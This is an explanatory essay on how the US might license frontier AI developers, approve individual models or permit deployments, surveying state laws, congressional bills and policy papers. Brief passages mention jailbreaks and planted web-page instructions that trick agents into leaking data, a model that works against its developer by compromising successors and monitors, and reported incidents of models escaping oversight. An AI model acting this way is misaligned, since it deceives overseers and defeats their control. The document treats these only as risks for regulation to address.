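# Licensing the Developer, the Model or the Deployment of Frontier AI

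## What a license is and what it can attach to

Under frontier AI licensing, a company would need the government's permission to build or release the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Licensing proposals have circulated in Washington since 2023, and they differ on what the government would license. Some would license the company that develops the models, some would have a regulator approve each model, and others would permit a particular way of offering a model, for a stated use or to stated users. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest developers, but none requires a license.

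### Permission first

A regulatory license is permission that a person or company must hold before doing something, and that the regulator can take away if the holder stops meeting its conditions. (Open-source licenses, by contrast, are private terms on which a developer lets other people use its software.) Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks all operate under such permissions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with two dozen contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, describes licensing as usually requiring a firm to get permission first, report to the government regularly, and follow rules that make the activity safer.

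The practical difference between a license and other tools shows when the regulator is slow, understaffed or unsure. A company that needs a license has to keep waiting, while under the other tools it can go ahead unless the government finds a reason to step in.

Registration comes closest to a license and is easy to confuse with one. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines it as a requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in a market. In July 2023 Hadfield, a legal scholar, joined Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in proposing a national registry of large models. Developers would tell the government how much computing power and data went into a model, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. The model would not have to meet any standard, so officials would have no grounds to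 refuse a complete and honest registration. The distinction is not always clear, though, because a registry can also have the power to remove a model from the market, as a licensing body can. Under the same proposal, commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, so the government could quickly halt the model's use by suspending its registration.

A disclosure duty is weaker than either. It requires a company to tell the public or the government certain facts, but it doesn't require anyone to act on them. For example, California's law requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, so the report need not come out before the product.

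Courts impose liability after someone has suffered harm. Officials don't have to guess in advance which models are dangerous, and the prospect of large damages gives a company reason to be careful. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe for a system that responds only after they occur. Victims also can't collect more in damages than the company can pay.

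Finally, a government can have a power to block, which lets it order a company to stop doing something that never required permission. Anderljung and colleagues give an example from finance. Nobody needs a license to sit on a company's board, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of publicly traded companies. Such an order has much the same effect as revoking a license, but the activity continues until the government has noticed the problem and made its case.

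### How a model becomes a product

A regulator who wanted to license "the model" would have to define that term, because a frontier model goes through several stages before it reaches users, and the company can change it at nearly every stage.

The main training run comes first. The developer assembles thousands of specialized chips in a data center and sets up a very large neural network whose internal numbers start out random. The network processes an enormous body of text and other data, typically predicting the next word or piece of a word, and the training software adjusts the numbers after each batch of data to reduce errors. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Security officials worry about theft of the weights because anyone who has them can run the model.

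The developer then post-trains the model, which means training it further to change its skills or behavior. The developer might train the model on examples of good answers, reward it for solving programming problems, or teach it to refuse requests for help with weapons. After release, the company can repeat post-training every few weeks and offer the new weights under the same product name.

Developers then add safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. They also connect the model to tools such as web search, a computer for running code, an email account or a payment system. Tools affect risk because without them a model can write a message or a program but cannot send or run it by itself.

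In the last stage, hosting, the company usually runs the model on servers it owns or rents, and customers use it through an app or an interface that lets their own software send requests. Some companies publish the weights instead. Anyone can then download, run and modify the open-weight model, but the download does not include the filters on the developer's servers.

Outsiders see only the end of this chain. Hadfield notes that someone who tests a hosted model cannot readily tell whether post-training or a filter produced a given answer, whether the company has altered the model since the test, or even which model received the question. Before outsiders have any access to a model, its developer may already be using it inside the company, a practice called internal deployment. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a developer might never release some models, and instead use them to create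 intellectual property that it sells in other forms.

The three kinds of license apply at different points in this process. A developer license attaches to the company, which would need it before starting the main training run. It would cover every later stage and every frontier model the company makes, as long as the company keeps operating safely. A model approval attaches to one model, in practice a particular set of weights, perhaps together with its safeguards. The regulator could give it before training, before release, or again at intervals while the model is in service. A deployment permit applies at the hosting stage and covers offering a particular model, with specified safeguards and tools, to a particular group, such as hospitals, vetted security researchers or the general public. The same weights could be permitted for one of those uses but not the others.

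The effect of revoking a license depends on what it attaches to. A company that lost its developer license would have to stop all frontier work. If it lost a model approval, it would have to withdraw that model but could keep selling its others. If it lost a deployment permit, it would have to end one service, but the same model could stay in use elsewhere.

A license can govern more than the stage at which a company must apply for it. Smith sketches a scheme with a separate license for each step, in which Microsoft would need one for the data center where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. But Smith also describes a single license, granted before development begins, that a company could keep only by meeting requirements throughout development and deployment. A government could also require a license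 only for deployment and refuse it to a company that had trained the model carelessly.

### Who a law covers and what it regulates

Every law of this kind also needs a coverage trigger, the test that decides who or what the law covers. The trigger can be quite different from the license object, which is what a license attaches to, but people arguing about one often mistake it for the other.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is not a licensing law, but it shows the gap between what triggers a rule and whom the rule binds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including post-training. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The trigger therefore depends on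 both the model's training compute and the company's revenue, but the heaviest duties fall on the company. It must write and follow a safety framework for all its frontier models that covers internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models.

A licensing law could use the same trigger for any kind of license. Crossing 10^26 operations could require a company to get a developer license, submit that one model for approval, or seek a permit for each use. A law could also use a company's yearly spending on AI as the trigger and require separate approval for every model the company makes. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023, warned that developers would find creative ways to account for training compute. That is a reason to look for a better trigger, but a legislature would still have to decide whether to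 license companies or models.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the license. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI as openly advocating licenses that year. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework that called for a licensing regime for advanced models.

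The most careful early treatment, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, came between the two. They distinguished a license to deploy a frontier model widely from a license to develop one. Their deployment license is a form of model approval, because the regulator judges a new model before wide release, much as drug regulators judge a new drug before sale. A permit for one stated use would be narrower. They thought a deployment license might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use it internally or give it to paid testers while it is still officially in development. A development license could therefore require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and the US program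 that requires most holders of certain dangerous pathogens to register and submit to inspection.

A footnote in the same paper adds that, in both cases, a government could license either the activity or the entity. Most of the later disagreement was about this choice. The term "development license" refers to a stage, and a regulator could issue one for a single training run or to a company for all its training runs. Those are very different powers, and in 2023 few people said which they meant.

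The white paper did not recommend immediate licensing either. It argued that only the highest-risk activities would justify a license, and that licenses for the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to their risks. Toner and Fist were more doubtful, judging licenses to train frontier models hard to put into practice because agencies lacked expertise, good practice in risk management had not matured, and a heavy burden would push developers to build systems that escaped the rules. They preferred to start with a registry.

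### The law in late 2026

State laws ended up closer to the registry than to the license. The most demanding bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bills that became law were milder and, as CSIS observes, mirrored existing industry practice.

California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 1, 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026 and starts on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state when its law was signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois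 duties phase in later, so in December 2026 only California's law is in operation. There is no federal license either. A June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core regulatory template that the three laws share, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The laws target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. A large developer must publish its safety framework and comply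 with it, summarize its risk assessments when it deploys a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

The company still decides whether to release a model. Its framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" (New York State Senate, 2026), but no official has to approve that decision. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The maximum first fine equals 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

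Illinois goes furthest. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit by an independent third party from January 1, 2028, and the final act keeps the audit. The published act also requires large developers to register. From January 1, 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. This resembles a license, but the statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the act includes no step at which the agency approves or refuses it. New York requires a similar filing, renewed every two years instead of annually. Both states register the company, whereas Hadfield's registry would have listed each model. If a developer fails to file, the Illinois agency can, after a hearing, charge it $1,000 a day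 plus its unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a year, and the act allows other penalties as well.

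## The case for licensing the developer

New York and Illinois will register the companies that build frontier models. A developer license would go further by letting an official turn a company down. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for focusing the law on companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar. They argue that a frontier AI law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI and address the risks from everything those companies do.

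They do not endorse a license. They describe possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to the kind of supervision nuclear plants face, and take no position on which to adopt, partly because they might disagree with each other. Supporters of a developer license can use most of this reasoning, but they have to make the case for the license themselves.

### Why training compute is a weak trigger

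Most frontier AI laws and bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 used that threshold as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above it especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to work through a question at length before answering. It outperformed other frontier models in math and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. These models also do better on many tasks with more computing power for each answer, which a limit on training compute does not count.

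Training compute is also hard to define. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the computing power used to generate that data counts. They would also need rules for training runs that fail and restart, and for models that keep learning after release. It would be especially awkward if a covered model helped discover a more efficient design, because the developer could use that design to train a stronger successor with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect states to answer them differently and companies to keep their models just under the threshold.

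A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. But researchers disagree about how to measure such properties, which would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A developer could also avoid the law by not looking for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather use a company's spending as the trigger. Their sample language covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Legislators can follow company spending more easily than training methods, a spending trigger should need less frequent updating, and a high threshold spares startups.

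The critics also worried that a fixed compute threshold would cover more and more companies as technology advanced. But in August 2026 only the largest training runs reached 10^26 operations, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The critics' other point has held up better, because smaller models can still escape the threshold. Both criticisms concern only what triggers coverage. The case for licensing companies also needs a reason to think that approving models would miss something.

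### Risks that no single model carries

Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples of what a regulator could miss even if it tested every model a developer made. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, such as a much better way to train models, and use it to build a powerful model of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that the developer relies on for safety. Managers might quietly abolish the internal checks that guard against such failures.

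Other risks come from combining models with each other or with a company's other resources. Suppose a developer keeps dangerous biological knowledge out of its most capable model, but has a weaker model with that knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but the capable model could use the weaker one's knowledge. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below the threshold. If a developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the company's other software, staff and strategies.

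Failures can also spread within a company, because developers use existing models to help build and monitor new ones. A model that worked against its developer's intentions could compromise its successors and the security systems that are meant to detect it.

These examples are hypothetical, but they support a developer license better than the criticism of compute does, because changing the trigger would not address them. A law on models could cover some of them, for instance by making a model's approval depend on the developer's security. But each condition like this would make it more like a law on companies.

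### The comparison with banks

American law requires a drug maker to get approval for each drug, while many of its rules for banks depend on a bank's size and other characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by what can go wrong after the sale. A drug maker can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a bank's internal failures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky.

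They think a widely used AI model is more like the financial product. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and they plant instructions on web pages to trick AI agents into revealing private information. A model that resists every known attack in March may be vulnerable in May, so its users depend on the developer to keep watching and repairing it. Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update weights almost weekly, which makes "the model" an unstable thing to regulate.

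The bank comparison works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do little about the copies, and the release is more like shipping a drug. The comparison also supports more than Ball and Ramakrishnan ask for, because a bank needs a charter before it can open, and the authority that granted the charter can close the bank. A charter licenses the company, and most recent proposals for AI have no equivalent.

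### What a developer license would add

A developer would apply for a license before its first frontier training run. It would have to show the regulator its safety management system, meaning its standing procedures, responsibilities and records for finding and controlling hazards. The application might explain who can stop a training run, which test results would lead them to stop it, and how an engineer's warning reaches them. It would also name an accountable officer. ARI's blueprint includes such an officer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

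The company would also need a security program for its weights, its algorithmic secrets and the employees with access to them. Once licensed, it would have to report serious incidents and let inspectors in. ARI wants a dedicated federal team to examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks.

A government could require most of this without a license. The license matters when an inspector finds a problem. Suppose inspectors learn that dozens of contractors can copy a developer's weights. Under a disclosure law, the agency might be able to fine the developer, but only if the developer had broken its own published policy. An agency with emergency powers could stop the work only if the danger was severe and imminent enough to meet the legal test. A licensing agency could suspend the license, or forbid new training runs until the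 developer fixed the problem. It could also refuse a license to a new company that had broken no rules but had nobody in charge of security.

An agency would probably hesitate to revoke a major developer's license, so the system would depend heavily on conditions and short suspensions.

### Which proposals license anyone

The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released in September 2023 is the only main proposal that clearly calls for licensing developers. An independent oversight body would run the system and could audit applicants. To keep a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. The framework was a short outline. Later proposals kept many of these duties but dropped the license.

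Ball's own plan is voluntary. The government would authorize competing private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that didn't join could still operate, but without that protection.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the main bipartisan effort in Congress. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would license auditors rather than developers. According to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license "independent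 verification organizations". Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to check whether the developer's safety framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it.

On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the same framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) again licenses only verifiers. A developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI over the past 36 months. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register. A "very large"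 developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk acceptable, which the bill defines as less than the model's expected benefits.

The bill's registration clause looks most like a developer license. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The penalty could be $10,000 for each day of violation, ten times the penalty in Illinois. But the statement requires the same kind of basic details as Illinois's, and the clause gives officials no grounds to reject a company for poor safety.

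The government's power to stop a developer comes from a separate section. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The power covers only particular models in an emergency, so a company with weak safety practices could continue until one of its models posed such a risk.

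Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, where they could go out of date. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for private verifiers over government testing because the necessary tests don't exist yet. But no healthy market of verifiers exists either, so ARI wants government staff to do all the examinations at first and to bring in private verifiers only once enough qualified ones are available.

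ARI's blueprint would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum safety standards and could order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The blueprint does not include a license. But ARI thinks development or deployment should stop during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, so the company would have to wait for a resolution, much like an applicant for a license.

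The remaining proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A contributor to Lawfare suggested an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on July 14. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

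Under Hassabis's plan, developers would voluntarily share their models with the new body up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The plan would not license anyone at first. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*). The plan's supporters include Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026)).

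The real FINRA has more power over companies than this. A brokerage firm generally has to join before it can do business with the public, and FINRA can reject its application or later expel it. If an AI body had the same control over membership, it would in effect be issuing developer licenses.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full text later, so details of the July bill may change. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

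### Ways around a developer license

A developer could split its research among several companies so that none of them reached the spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this kind of evasion before. Banking regulators look for common control, and labor law can treat nominally separate businesses as one employer. A split to avoid the law would also be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

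The FRONTIER Act follows this approach by counting affiliates' revenue and spending together. But read literally, its July definition of an affiliate covers only companies connected "through an intermediary", which leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Drafters could easily fix that, but it would be harder to cover an independent partner that pays for a data center or does part of the training under contract, because neither company controls the other.

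Dangerous developers that really are small pose a more serious problem. Ball estimated in 2025 that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop this year would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. A $1 billion trigger would give the government a year or two of warning before companies the law didn't cover caught up. Ball sees this warning as a main benefit of watching the frontier, since it shows the government which capabilities many more people will soon have.

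Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for a world in which many small developers can build dangerous models. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and would still supervise the largest developers because some dangers would appear there first or in a more severe form.

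The FRONTIER Act has two gaps. It counts a company as large based on revenue as well as spending, so one that spent $5 billion on a model but used it only internally and earned almost nothing would be exempt from the safety framework, audit and registration requirements. A trigger based on spending alone, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would cover that company. The bill also lets the agency raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop.

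Finally, a company can have excellent procedures on paper and then ignore or rewrite them. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball write that in the past two years all three top AI companies have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. They give no examples, and ARI is campaigning for binding standards. But OpenAI did revise its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

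The FRONTIER Act would still let developers revise their frameworks, as long as they met federal minimum requirements. After a major change, a developer would have 30 days to publish a justification. A developer license could be stricter. It could include the most important commitments as conditions, which the company would need permission to weaken. ARI's proposal would have a similar effect, through federal standards that could never fall below a level already set.

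A company that leaves its procedures unchanged but doesn't follow them is harder to catch. Outside verifiers can help, but under the FRONTIER Act each very large developer would hire its own, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by putting the verifier's license at risk if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. ARI would also have developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer, and rotate examiners.

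ARI would have government staff test the models as well as inspect the company. A test might show that a model had become dangerous and the developer had not responded, while an inspection might show that the developer had skipped its own tests. A developer license that relied only on inspections would give the regulator little independent evidence of what the models could do.

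## The case for approving each model

Under model approval, a developer could release each frontier model only after a regulator had tested what the model can do or checked the developer's own tests.

Supporters argue that catastrophic risk comes mostly from particular abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Testers can look for those abilities before release. Even a developer with good procedures can produce a model that has them, because developers do not choose a model's skills one by one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, warns that some skills appear suddenly as models grow, although researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are.

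Anthropic had been testing models under a published safety policy for years when it announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had made a breakthrough in cybersecurity. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, that model prompted the June executive order on government access to new models. An inspector who visited Anthropic before and after the training run might have found identical procedures, but the company would have had a much more dangerous model by the second visit. Anthropic found and announced the abilities itself, so the episode doesn't prove that a regulator would catch what a company misses.

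Companies also have reasons to hurry. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. Its control lab had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance but had not tested for toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. American drug law took its present form a year later, when Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

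### From training plan to release

*Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, that would judge models rather than the products companies build on them.

A developer would first tell the agency how much computing power it planned to use for training. Most projects would need nothing more, because only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would require approval. The agency could also require approval for a somewhat smaller model if it had an unusual design.

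For a larger project, the agency would appoint a board of its own senior officials and inspectors, together with independent machine-learning experts. The board would follow the model through to release and make the decision at every gate. Before training, the developer would give the board a full description of the model's design, training data and intended users, a training schedule, and a security plan for every place that would hold the weights. The developer would also have to predict the model's scores at several points during training, give a margin of error and defend the prediction. A developer that predicted scores that were too high would pay for security it didn't need, while one that predicted scores that were too low could have its run paused by the board.

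Training could not begin until the board approved this application. The early gate is there mainly to protect the weights from theft.

During the training run, which usually lasts several months, the developer would save copies of the unfinished model and test them. If one matched the best existing models a third of the way through, with large improvements still to come, the board could halt training. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer would list the requirements the model had to meet before release and plan experiments to prove that it met each one. One requirement might be a maximum rate of biased answers on a particular test. The requirements for a model used by a few trusted employees would differ from those for a model released to the public.

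After training, the developer would run the experiments and submit the results as they came in. Agency staff would have full access to the weights. They could repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the developer which ones, and add private tests. If the model failed an item, the developer could retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to offer it to a narrower group for whom that item mattered less. The board would then review all the evidence together. If satisfied, it would issue a card stating where and how the developer could use the model, and any other use would be illegal.

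The approval would have no fixed expiry date, but the agency could suspend or revoke it at any time. The developer would report incidents and admit inspectors. The developer and the agency would keep testing the model as people found new ways to draw out its abilities. The developer would also tell the agency about further safety training, which might mean repeating some tests.

Much of this overlaps with a developer license, particularly the security plan, but the developer would have to satisfy the board again for each new model. As with a developer license, a company could cheat. It might copy a newly trained model and use the copy internally before the board had decided, or win approval for one model and serve customers another. *Certified Safe* rates this kind of cheating among the hardest problems and relies partly on whistleblowers to expose it. In 2015, for example, a Volkswagen employee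 defied supervisors and told regulators about software that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, which the company had installed in 11 million vehicles.

### The drug model and the permit model

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examine the comparison between AI and drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that drug makers have a strong reason to cooperate with the regulator. Their newest products earn more than their older ones, so even a profitable company will soon need approval again. *Certified Safe* applies the same reasoning to AI developers, whose best models fall behind the competition within a year.

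But the FDA relies on evidence that an AI regulator would not have. A company tests a new drug on people in several phases and needs the agency's consent before each one. The trials can take a decade, and reviewers then spend six to ten months on the application. Statisticians can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and records of earlier drugs help them estimate risks such as long-term heart problems. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this method suits AI, because it was built for "large samples and well-defined risks," in a phrase that *Certified Safe* quotes. Testers can run one model thousands of times but may still miss a rare misuse they did not think to try. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that regulators tend to assume future harms will resemble past ones.

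The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a draft bill with a different design, which would create a new federal agency for frontier AI. The blogger thezvi went through the text section by section in *RTFB*. The bill sorts models into four levels of concern. Models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*, would start in the lowest level and face no restrictions. At the second level, developers would register their training plans, test the model every month, and stop training and report to the agency if the model scored 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks.

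At the third level, a developer would need one permit for its hardware, another to train the model, a third to possess the weights and a fourth to deploy it. The last three would each cover one particular model, and a substantial change would require a new application. The fourth would name a final version of the model and a specific set of users, so it is partly a model approval and partly a deployment permit. Developers of narrow systems, such as weather forecasting models, could use a form less than two pages long. The agency would write the rules for the highest level later, considering factors such as whether the developer had mathematical proof that the model was safe. thezvi thinks no current model could meet that standard, which would make the highest level a ban for now.

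Three randomly chosen judges would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A rejected developer could appeal to a board and then to a court. Training the model after a rejection would be a felony. But thezvi points out that using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be only a misdemeanor, which gives a company some reason not to apply.

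Under *Certified Safe*, the developer and the agency would agree on the requirements while the model was still in training. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the judges would score an application on the developer's safety plans, ability to forecast capabilities and reputation, and the agency would later set the passing score. thezvi worries that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would win approval, and that officials could turn down a company they disliked. thezvi also thinks repeated appeals guard against the less serious error, because approving a dangerous model would be worse than rejecting a safe one.

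Choosing judges at random would make them harder to lobby, but they would know nothing about the model until the application arrived. The board in *Certified Safe* would have followed the model for months, so it would understand the model better but might find it harder to refuse a project it had helped.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* lists a successor bill from April 2025, which would set testing requirements for advanced models.

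### Blocking a release instead of approving it

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government stop a model without requiring companies to ask for approval first. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026) first reported the terms in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, relying on aides and others close to the talks.

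Under the proposed Senate bill, developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

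On September 16 a coalition that included ARI (2026) asked the Senate for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. Its letter cited incidents over the summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and it called for more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them to the public.

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that a bill might not appear before the November election. The three senators do not seem to have published any text since. In October the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems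 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as comprehensive.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, mostly abroad, and in 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a company could sell a new drug.

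Prior approval also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough, so inconclusive evidence keeps it off the market. Under the Senate plan, officials would have to judge a model unsafe to block it, and be ready to defend that judgment in court. Officials who can only block releases also need advance notice. Without it they might act too late, especially if the company had already published the weights.

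In practice the two can be similar. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to recall products is an approval regulator "in all but name," presumably because companies would check with it before launching. The Center for American Progress similarly considers the Trump administration's actions since April 2026 a de facto licensing regime, even though no single step created one. Anthropic's proposal combines testing with a power to block or reverse deployments, while under OpenAI's the evaluator could not block anything, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

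### Whether tests can support a decision

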